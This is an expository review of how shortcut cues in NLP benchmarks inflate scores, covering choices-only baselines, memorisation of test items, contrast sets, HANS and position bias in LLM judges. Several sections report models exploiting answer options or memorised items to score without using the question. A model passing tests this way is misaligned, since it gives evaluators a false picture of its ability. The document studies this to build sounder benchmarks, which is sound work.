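Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard for datasets. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should predict the answer by itself. The word "amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that a review can also be sarcastic or call a film "far from amazing". The reader gets the meaning from the words in combination. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word *x* and two possible labels *y*,

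*p*(*y* | *x*) = 0.5.

In other words, among the items that contain any given word, each label is right half the time.

They then show how biased writers upset this balance. Imagine a writer who draws items at random from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative item, the writer rejects the item with probability *r* and draws again. All the positive items with "amazing" survive, but only a fraction 1 − *r* of the negative ones do. The share of "amazing" items that are positive is therefore

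1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The share is 50% with no bias, 56% if *r* is 0.2, 67% if *r* is 0.5, and 100% if the writer rejects every negative item. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people write this way, only that the model approximates the result of their habits. In the model, collecting more items from the same writers doesn't help, because the share stays at 1 / (2 − *r*). Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if the instructions bias them all in the same way.

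To find such words in a real dataset, they use a standard statistical test:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times a word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances that go with a particular label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for the three labels of SNLI. They tested all 28,000 words in SNLI. With so many words, some would look biased by chance, so they set a threshold that works out to a *z* of about 5. At that threshold, the test flags a word that appears 100 times if about 57% of its appearances go with one label, and a word that appears 10,000 times if about 36% do.

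The test flagged many more words than earlier audits had, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". But it measures how certain we can be that a word is linked to a label, not how well the word predicts that label. A word that goes with a label 36% of the time instead of 33% is almost useless for prediction on its own, though a model might combine thousands of such words. The test also flags more words in larger datasets, where smaller differences are detectable.

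The main objection is that some of these links are legitimate. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" probably doesn't. Only "pizza" is a cue in the sense used here, because "amazing" bears on the right answer.

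Eisenstein also shows that a word can predict the label even when writers are unbiased. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that writers of both positive and negative reviews use negation ("wasn't delicious") 10% of the time. Then 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive. The word would stop predicting the label only if writers used negation in exactly half of their sentences, which nobody does. He concludes that almost every real dataset will fail the strict standard, and that finding the harmful links takes knowledge of the subject as well as counting.

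Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing every word would leave other cues in place and could remove useful knowledge. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive in the training set, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the four pairs, and it may then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would leave longer combinations as cues, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Balancing could also remove the knowledge that people are usually happy to receive a gift, which a reader should assume when they know nothing else about the situation.

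Removing one cue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we delete every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a cue against contradiction.

The strict standard is therefore best used to find candidates. A count can flag both "pizza" and "amazing", but someone still has to decide which of them is relevant to the answer.

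### Available cues and used cues

An audit shows that a cue was available, but it doesn't show that a model used it. Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments on COPA. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same 500 items, then divided the test items into an easy group, which a model had solved from the options alone in all three of its runs, and a hard group containing the rest.

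| Model and training data | Easy items | Hard items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| BERT, balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |

Both models could use the same cues, but BERT's gap between easy and hard items was about twice as large. The balanced training set added a mirrored version of each item, made by changing the premise. After training on it, BERT did almost equally well on both groups. The gap therefore probably came from cues in the original training data rather than from some other difference between the groups.

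The evidence from the inference datasets is also mixed. Gururangan and colleagues found that three leading models of the time got 92% to 93% of the easy SNLI items right but only 69% to 73% of the hard ones. This suggests that the models used the cues, though the hard items may also have been more difficult in other ways. Gardner and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. The words that their test had linked most strongly to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least strongly linked words did. But they acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

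Other results show that models don't always rely on available cues. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports cues in the hypotheses of 90.1% of MultiNLI items and 71.9% of SNLI items, and in COPA's options. But models that learned COPA from a prompt and a few examples did not rely on the cues in its options. In the BenchMarker audit, ten models averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on items without them, so the shortcuts gave no visible advantage.

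*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all scored about 35% on MultiNLI test items with the premises removed, the same as always giving the most common label. The model that Poliak and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone had scored 55%. But the other three had trained only on complete items, so they may have used the cues whenever a premise was present and fallen back on one label when it was not.

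## Tests that take the question away

BERT's 71% on the premises alone came from a partial-input test, which removes part of each item before the model answers. In multiple-choice tests, the missing part is usually the question. A model given only "Oslo" and "Rome" has no way to determine which is right, because the question could be about latitude or population. If it still picks the right option clearly more often than chance, the options must contain information about the answer.

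Researchers measure this choices-only accuracy in two ways. They can train a new model on sets of options with the right one marked, then test it on sets it has not seen. This shows how much a model can learn from the options in that dataset. Or they can give an existing model only the options and tell it to choose, which shows how well that model can already pick the right answer without the question.

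Some tests need a higher baseline than blind guessing. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) also reports the score of a rule that never reads the question and always picks the option that was most often right in the training data. This rule gets 28.1%, so a choices-only score of about 28% on that test would show little more than that some options are right more often than others.

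### Training on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's own training items if it had any. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test items and tested on the other half.

The last column of the table makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. Suppose the model can identify the answer on a share *s* of the items and guesses among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy *A* is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, so *s* = (*kA* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

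| Benchmark | Number of options | Accuracy from options alone | Share identified, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro has questions about images, and the model got half of them right with neither the image nor the question.

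GoldenSwag ranks at the top even though its makers tried to fix this problem. Chizhov and colleagues found that a model could get up to 70% on HellaSwag when prompted with only the endings, so they selected a subset on which such prompting worked less well. But a model trained on the endings did even better on this subset than on the original. Similarly, Turner and Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out among TruthfulQA's four options worked well. A later version gave each question only one wrong option, but the trained model still got 83%. Both fixes dealt with one way of finding the answer and left others in place.

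A difference in training can explain why the result for MMLU-Pro seems to contradict the BenchMarker audit, which found shortcuts in 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The audit's judges had no training on the benchmark, while the training of Chandak and colleagues' model included thousands of wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, so it could learn what they had in common. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before this training and 41% afterwards. The extra 18 points depend on patterns that a model would have to learn from MMLU-Pro itself or something very like it.

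A trained score is also only a lower limit on what the options give away, since a better classifier might find more.

### Models that have not trained on the test

Chatbots usually take these tests without such training, but the patterns may still help them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from ARC (school science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag, and 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

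The researchers then tested one possible explanation, that the models had seen the test items in training and remembered the answers. They gave each model the question with the right answer printed four times, as A, B, C and D, and asked it to name the correct letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do this, and none did noticeably better than the baseline. This rules out memory of the letter, but a model might still remember the wording of the right answer.

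In another test, the models saw one option at a time and labeled it true or false. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options seems to have helped. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single endings. This fits the earlier finding that machine-written endings can differ in style from human ones, since a model can detect style in a single ending.

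In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute models' ability to answer without the question to memory. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks in English and Chinese, leaving out chat models because they may refuse to answer without a question. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% on complete HellaSwag items and 74.9% on the endings alone.

Shuffling the options barely changed the average choices-only score on ARC, from 38.4% to 38.2%, so the models were not relying on the position of the right answer. But when Cao and colleagues kept the right option and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They concluded that the models had probably been trained on the original sets of options and had memorized which one was right.

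To test this, they deliberately trained models on test items from 15 subjects and compared the results with 15 subjects they held back. On MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B's choices-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in the subjects it trained on, and from 27.7% to 36.5% in the others. Most of the gain in the trained subjects must therefore have come from memorizing particular items. The smaller rise in the other subjects suggests that the model also learned some general cues. Its 36.5% score there is close to the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' model scored on MMLU.

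The experiment shows that memory can produce high choices-only scores, but not that existing models got theirs this way. A drop in score when the wrong options are replaced is also weak evidence for memory, because the replacement removes other information. A model that sees "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" can guess that the question was about renewable resources, but not if "trees" appears with three wrong answers from unrelated questions.

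Cao and colleagues also propose a way to detect memorised items. They shuffle the options four times and flag an item if the model finds the answer at least twice without the question. To test this, they trained a model on 5,000 HellaSwag items and mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items it had not trained on. The method flagged 85% of the HellaSwag items, and 76% of the items it flagged were from HellaSwag. However, training on HellaSwag also teaches a model cues that work on HellaSwag items it has never seen, as Chandak and colleagues showed with their 87% result. The test included no unseen HellaSwag items, so we can't tell from it whether the method detects memorised items or learned cues. Even a model that guessed at random each time would be flagged on 26% of items, because it would get at least two of the four right.

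### Taking the options away instead

Another approach keeps the question and removes the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. Some were reasoning models, trained to write out a chain of thought before every answer.

Scores should be higher with options, if only because a model can guess. To measure any further advantage, Raman and colleagues define an exploitation score:

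*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*

Here *A*_MC is accuracy with *k* options, and *A*_FT is accuracy when the model has to write its own answer. The formula is easier to understand when rearranged:

*E* = *A*_MC − [*A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k*]

The part in square brackets is the expected score of a model that works out the answer when it can and otherwise guesses blindly.

Suppose a model gets 80 of every 100 questions right with four options and 60 without them. Guessing at random on the other 40 would add 10, for a total of 70. The model gets 80, which is 10 more than that, so *E* is 0.10. The original formula gives the same result: (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

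Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Models sometimes work out a slightly wrong answer and then pick the nearest option, which would be an innocent explanation for the gain, but this happened in only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

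Despite its name, the exploitation score doesn't measure the use of cues. Students who solve an equation by trying each option in it, or who find an arithmetic mistake because no option matches their result, use the question as well as the options. Strict marking of written answers can also raise the score, and Raman and colleagues marked some numerical answers wrong for giving too many digits. Very good models have little room to improve when given options. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% without options, so on four-option questions its *E* could not exceed 0.17 even if it got everything right with them.

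### Reasoning before the options appear

A model can use the options in its reasoning only if it has already seen them, so Raman and colleagues tried a two-step format. The model first reasons from the question alone and reaches an answer. It then sees the options and must reply with a single letter. It can still match its answer to an option, but it can't write out a comparison of the options or test them one by one.

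In this format, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models did without options. All but one of the models compared scored higher when they saw the options first, even after a correction for what each could do from the options alone.

The method works less well for reasoning models, which start reasoning again as soon as they see the options. Raman and colleagues avoided this by using the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning they could switch off for the second step. These models gained more from seeing the options early than any of the non-reasoning models did.

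A further experiment replaced one option in each item with "No other option is correct". On four-option items, this was the right answer a quarter of the time. When it was right, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it only 58% of the time. The model seems to have relied partly on one of the other options being correct.

The same change narrowed the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models on the choices-only test. With the ordinary options, every reasoning model had done better than every non-reasoning one, and the average difference was 12.6 points. With the new option, it was 5.3 points. Some of this drop occurred because reasoning models often treated the item as a trick when the question was missing. They chose "No other option is correct" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the other models.

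### Guessing the missing question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that models sometimes earn high choices-only scores through skill rather than a shallow trick. They gave 12 models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning. When given only the options, all the models did better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

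If reasoning made models much better at finding shortcuts, it should substantially raise choices-only accuracy. Reasoning raised that accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When models saw the question as well as the choices, the paper's introduction reports 27 improvements, while its results section reports 25 significant ones. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy only slightly.

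This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better at choosing answers without seeing the question. But they compared different models, which also differ in size and training. Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself, which is a better test of what the reasoning adds.

To find out how the models chose answers, the researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models wrote for ARC items shown without the question. They sorted the reasoning into five strategies, and one piece could contain several.

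| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | An option about needing energy to survive is true of all living things |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders don't eat grass |
| Finding a pattern among the options | Three of the four resources are non-renewable |
| Guessing the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

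Only the last of these is a plain shortcut. It was also the only strategy with a statistically significant link to failure, roughly halving the odds of a right answer. (According to the paper's text, reasoning that failed to support the chosen answer also predicted failure, but the *p*-value in its table is 0.067, above the 0.05 threshold.) On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

When a model guessed a question and got the item right, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it got the item wrong, the figures were 9% and 13%. In the earlier study, which used weaker models, Balepur and colleagues found a match in 42% of 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 used a guessed question to pick the right answer.

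The results call for caution because the researchers used their own judgement to classify the strategies, and the three models they studied did especially well without the question. The prompt told the models to use any strategy necessary, which may have encouraged guesses they would not otherwise make. A guessed question that matches the original doesn't show how the model arrived at it, since the model may have seen the item in training. Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule this out, although none of the guesses repeated the original wording exactly. The evidence also depends on whether written reasoning reflects how a model chose.

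One of their examples shows how a shallow cue can be removed. The question was whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen item that was also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle.

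Guessing the question takes knowledge, but a model that does so isn't answering from the question's content. If it guesses "Which is a renewable resource?", it will choose "trees" even if the real question was which of the four is a metal. On mirrored pairs it would score 50%, just like a model that always picked the longest option. But the score suggests different abilities in the two models, because a model that can reconstruct a question and answer it could probably have answered the real one.

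*From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether twelve current models could reconstruct questions from four medical benchmarks using only the four answer options. The best model recovered about 25% of the questions, and models that did better on the ordinary test tended to recover more. Either medical knowledge or memory of the published questions could explain these results.

The BenchMarker audit gives another reason to distinguish between the ways a model can succeed without the question. When given the question, models did much better on the items they could solve from the options alone than on the rest, but slightly worse on the items that Balepur and colleagues had flagged as shortcuts. An item may be easy with or without its question because it covers familiar facts, so success on both versions is not evidence that a model used a cue.

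### What a high score does not show

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference. They trained one copy of RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it got 70% right. Another copy trained on complete items got 91%.

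They then took items that a simpler model could solve, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words and short phrases, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, so the right label was contradiction. The new premise had her sitting on an ox in the middle of the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

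RoBERTa got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, so it was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger write that its accuracy was consistently above 70%, but their table shows only 42% accuracy when the right label changed from neutral to entailment. Cues in the hypothesis may still have influenced the model in these cases. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be ignoring the rest of the item.

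Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why testing a model trained on hypotheses alone doesn't show whether a different model, trained on complete items, relies on cues. The first model had to learn the cues because it had nothing else to learn. Removing the premise from the second model's input doesn't solve the problem either, because that model has never seen an item without a premise and may behave oddly.

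Their alternative is to swap in a premise from another item. Two unrelated sentences should nearly always be neutral, so a model that predicted "contradiction" before the swap should change its answer. If it doesn't, it was probably relying on the hypothesis. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* applies a similar check to multiple choice by pairing each question with another question's options. A model that depends on the question should then do no better than chance.

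Elazar and colleagues tested ten datasets and found that models relied on partial input in some but not others, a less reassuring result than Srikanth and Rudinger's. Adding more solved examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on the ordinary test but made it less likely to change its answer after a swap, so accuracy alone would have made the extra examples look like an improvement.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, try to measure the influence of the options within a single model. They take the model's two highest-scoring options and calculate how much it prefers the higher-scoring one when the question is blanked out. They attribute the rest of the preference to the question. They call a decision choice-sensitive if the options contribute more to the preference than the question does. About 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt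 listed the options, and 50% to 60% were when the model scored each option separately as a continuation of the question.

These figures are easy to overinterpret, because a decision can count as choice-sensitive even when the question favors the same answer. Suppose a model prefers A to B by 2 units without the question and by 3 with it. The decision counts as choice-sensitive because the choices alone contribute 2 units and the question adds only 1, but that 1 also favors A. Elazar and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar input also applies to blanking out the question.

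The scoring method can also create a preference. When Cho and colleagues replaced a wrong HellaSwag ending with "Hello, everyone.", Llama-3.1-8B gave this phrase the highest score in 93% of items. They scored each ending by its total probability, which favors short, common phrases, so the result probably reflects the scoring more than the model's ability to follow the story.

### What a low score does not show

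A dataset can contain cues even when its choices-only score is at chance. If the right option always repeated a word from the question and the wrong ones never did, a solver could get every item right by matching words. A model that saw only the options would have nothing to match them against, so it would score at chance.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in a natural language inference dataset, choosing the pairs so that the two words together gave away the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, while A with F meant contradiction. Each code word on its own appeared equally often with all three labels. A model given only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore can't do better than chance using these codes, but a model given both can get every label right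 without understanding the sentences.

They also looked for such patterns in real data. BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI when given only the hypotheses. Adding the last noun of each premise raised this to 74.6%. With that extra word, BERT solved about 15% of the items it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". BERT correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training data usually smile at cameras.

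Feng and colleagues regard the added noun as a cue because it looks useless to a person. Whether it is useless in this example is debatable, since a child looking at a camera is probably less likely to be crying. But the noun doesn't settle the answer, and a hypothesis-only test can't detect that a model has learned to treat it as decisive.

This matters for dataset builders who use partial-input tests as a filter. SWAG, a predecessor of HellaSwag, uses wrong endings that were chosen to fool a group of models, including some that saw only part of each item. As Feng and colleagues point out, BERT then solved the dataset easily when it saw the complete items. The filter had made the endings hard for the models in the group, but a stronger model could still find patterns that those models had missed.

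## Tests that change the item so the cue points the wrong way

Partial-input tests can't show what a model does when it has the question. To find out, a tester can give the model the whole item, then change the item so that the right answer switches but the cue stays where it was. Niven and Kao did this with their mirrored arguments. Only a model that uses the content can change its answer to match. The design can also expose cues that combine the question with the options, such as a word they share, as long as the tester keeps that cue in place.

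### Scoring pairs

BERT's 50% on the mirrored arguments could have come from following a cue or from guessing. Pair scoring separates the two by counting a pair only if the model gets both versions right. A model that always follows the cue scores 0%, and one that guesses at random averages 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

The table adds three policies that use the content. It assumes that a model answering from the content is right 90% of the time on each version, and that its results on the two versions are independent.

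| Policy | Single items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 50% | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Content on half the pairs, cue on half | 70% | 40.5% |
| Content on half the pairs, guessing on half | 70% | 53% |
| Content only | 90% | 81% |

The two mixed policies have the same accuracy, but the one that uses the cue gets far fewer pairs right. If a model gets half the individual items right but fewer than 25% of the pairs, it is choosing the same option for both items in a pair more often than a guesser would.

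### Pairs made from existing questions

Researchers call a set of such small changes a contrast set. People usually write the changed versions by hand, and a rewritten question may be easier or harder than the original. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, avoided rewriting by searching existing datasets for questions whose right answers could serve as each other's wrong options. For example, one question is what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and another is what increases moisture. The answers are "the sun" and "rain", and each appears, in nearly the same words, among the other question's wrong options. Giving both questions only these two options produces a pair with the same options but different right answers.

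Balepur and Rudinger built a contrast set of 820 questions this way, or 410 pairs, from 7,611 questions about common sense and school science. They tested 12 open models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Many of the models did better than chance on the original questions when given only the answer options. A model that ranked high because of that ability should have ranked lower on the contrast set, but none fell far. Kendall's tau between the original and contrast rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models did not rely on choices-only shortcuts when the question was included.

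The study's evidence better supports the narrower claim that no model relied on shortcuts much more than the others. If all 12 had relied equally on cues in the options, they would all have lost accuracy and kept their ranks. Pair scores would help, but the study reports accuracy on single questions. Each option in a pair is also the right answer to some question, so a style that marks right answers in these datasets would appear in both options. The test therefore shows how models rank once much of the cue is gone, but does not show whether they would follow the cue when it conflicts with the question.

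*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also uses right answers as wrong options. It combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and has the model assign an option to each question. With five questions and 20 options from QuALITY, a test on long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the researchers filled the list with answers to unrelated questions instead, no model did worse than on the ordinary test, so the length of the list did not cause the drop. The weaker models had apparently been ruling out bad options. Ruling out options can be a legitimate use of the question, so the drop by itself does not measure cue-following.

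### Items built around a suspected cue

Testers can also start from a cue and write items on which it points to the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2019 with HANS, a test of natural language inference with two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". It targets the habit of answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. There are three versions of the cue:

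- Word overlap: "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not mean that the actor encouraged the lawyer.
- Subsequence, an unbroken run of words: "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not mean that the senators did.
- Constituent, a complete phrase or clause: "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not establish that the student waited.

Half the items in HANS are real entailments, so a model that always follows the cue scores 50%. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. BERT then scored about 52% on HANS, and RoBERTa scored 74%.

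In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave HANS items to the chatbots of the time as part of a test called Shortcut Suite. The table shows accuracy with prompts that had no solved examples and didn't ask for reasoning. Each cell gives the figure for agreeing items first, then the figure for conflict items.

| Model | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
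| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |

Yuan and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step reduced their use of shortcuts. This seems right for GPT-4, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on the constituent conflict items and hardly changed on the agreeing items. LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on the conflict items but fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on the agreeing ones. Its average stayed at 48%, so it was answering "entailment" less often without getting better at judging when that answer was correct.

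A model can appear to follow a cue when it is giving every item the same answer. Given a few solved examples, ChatGLM3-6B got 100% of the agreeing items and 0% of the conflict items right for all three cues. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI items, about what a model would get by giving them all the same label, so it may have answered "entailment" regardless of the wording. HANS can't rule this out because every item contains the cue.

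Shortcut Suite adds its other three cues to ordinary MultiNLI items, so accuracy can be compared with and without each cue. It appends a remark such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, repeats phrases such as "and red is red" at different positions, or rewrites the premise in biblical style. The negation remark cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. GPT-4 may have learned to link "not" with contradiction, or it may have answered "neutral" because the premise had no information about colors. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

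The newest conflict items are video clips. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. In 620 clips the words suggest the wrong answer, often because the speaker is sarcastic. In another 280, the words suggest the right answer and a facial expression or gesture is misleading. Eight small open models got 5.5% to 32.7% of the first group right and 89.6% to 99.3% of the second. Three of them also saw the first group as silent video, and adding a transcript lowered their accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points, so the words were causing errors on clips they could otherwise get right.

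Words are usually good evidence of how a speaker feels, so they are not a cue in the strict sense. The researchers also kept a clip in the first group only if most of a panel of text-only models misread its transcript, which made low scores likely. The 5.5% score came from a model that read only the transcripts. Reversing all its answers would have given 94.4%, even though it never saw or heard the speaker. A model can therefore score high on conflict items by answering against the cue. Agreeing items help detect this strategy, because the reversed answers were right on only 0.7% of the second group.

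### Swapping the order

If the suspected cue is an option's position, the tester can swap the options without writing new items and check whether the model still picks the same one. For items with four options, a rule called CircularEval counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations of the options. Eltahir and colleagues point out that this lowers the chance of guessing an item right from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. If the letters stay in place when the options move, the swap can't show whether a model prefers the first position or the letter A. Swapping only the letters would distinguish these preferences.

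The same method works when a model judges which of two replies is better, a common way to evaluate chatbots. The tester doesn't need to know which one is. If the model picks a different reply when their order is swapped, at least one of its choices is wrong, unless the replies are equally good.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary had been winning 74% of the decisions, so they first made the summaries nearly equal in length, after which the longer one won 57%. When the judges had to choose a winner, the order of the two summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent judge, and on up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

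A judge choosing at random would also contradict itself on half the pairs, so the 53% alone is not evidence of a position cue. But a random judge would favor the two positions equally often. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders about 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

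The preferred position also varies between studies of the same judge. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the same preference on another set of summaries. Order affected 329 comparisons there, and GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in both orders in 273 of them. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the reply shown first won on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini judged. Position bias therefore seems to depend on the task and prompt as well as the model. It also differed greatly between models in *BayesJudge*, where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders in 794 cases and the first in only one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little bias.

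Judges may use position mainly to break ties. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when two replies are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "Equal" and having them assess each criterion separately. But the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict were barely more alike than the rest. Zarei and colleagues suggest that nearly all the summaries were too close for the judges to separate easily.

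Order also affects judges that score replies against a rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the top-ranked reply changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when the researchers balanced the order within the rubric instead of keeping it fixed. The wording of a comparison can also bias answers. The survey describes 2025 experiments in which models given equivalent math questions leaned toward "more", "less" or "equal", depending on which word the question used.

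### Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

Another edit replaces the right option with "none of the above" and leaves the question and the wrong options unchanged. A model that works out the answer should notice that the answer is missing and pick "none of the above". A model that remembers the old answer, or chooses by a cue in the options, has no such reason to pick it. Salido and colleagues used this edit in 2025 to separate reasoning from memory. Raman and colleagues found that removing the right answer lowered most models' accuracy by 2 to 15 points.

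The result depends heavily on the options that remain. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the other options came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. When the items kept their own wrong options, models chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but 7% to 37% of the time on a dataset of European human rights cases. A model has to reject every other option before it can safely choose "none", which may be harder than recognising a right answer. The low figures on legal cases may therefore reflect weak knowledge of the law rather than the use of cues.

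Even the wording of the correct option can affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on five-option math problems whose right answer was always the last option. The model got 16.7% right when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above".

Eltahir and colleagues compared two ways of letting a model decline to answer. In the combined list, the instructions allowed "none" but the list did not include it, and Qwen3-8B still answered 99.8% of the questions whose right answer the researchers had removed. When they asked the same questions one at a time and included "none of these" as an option, the model answered only 45.7% of them. But it also declined 19% of the questions that did have a right answer, up from 0% with the combined list. So part of the improvement may have come from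 the model being more willing to pick "none" on any question.

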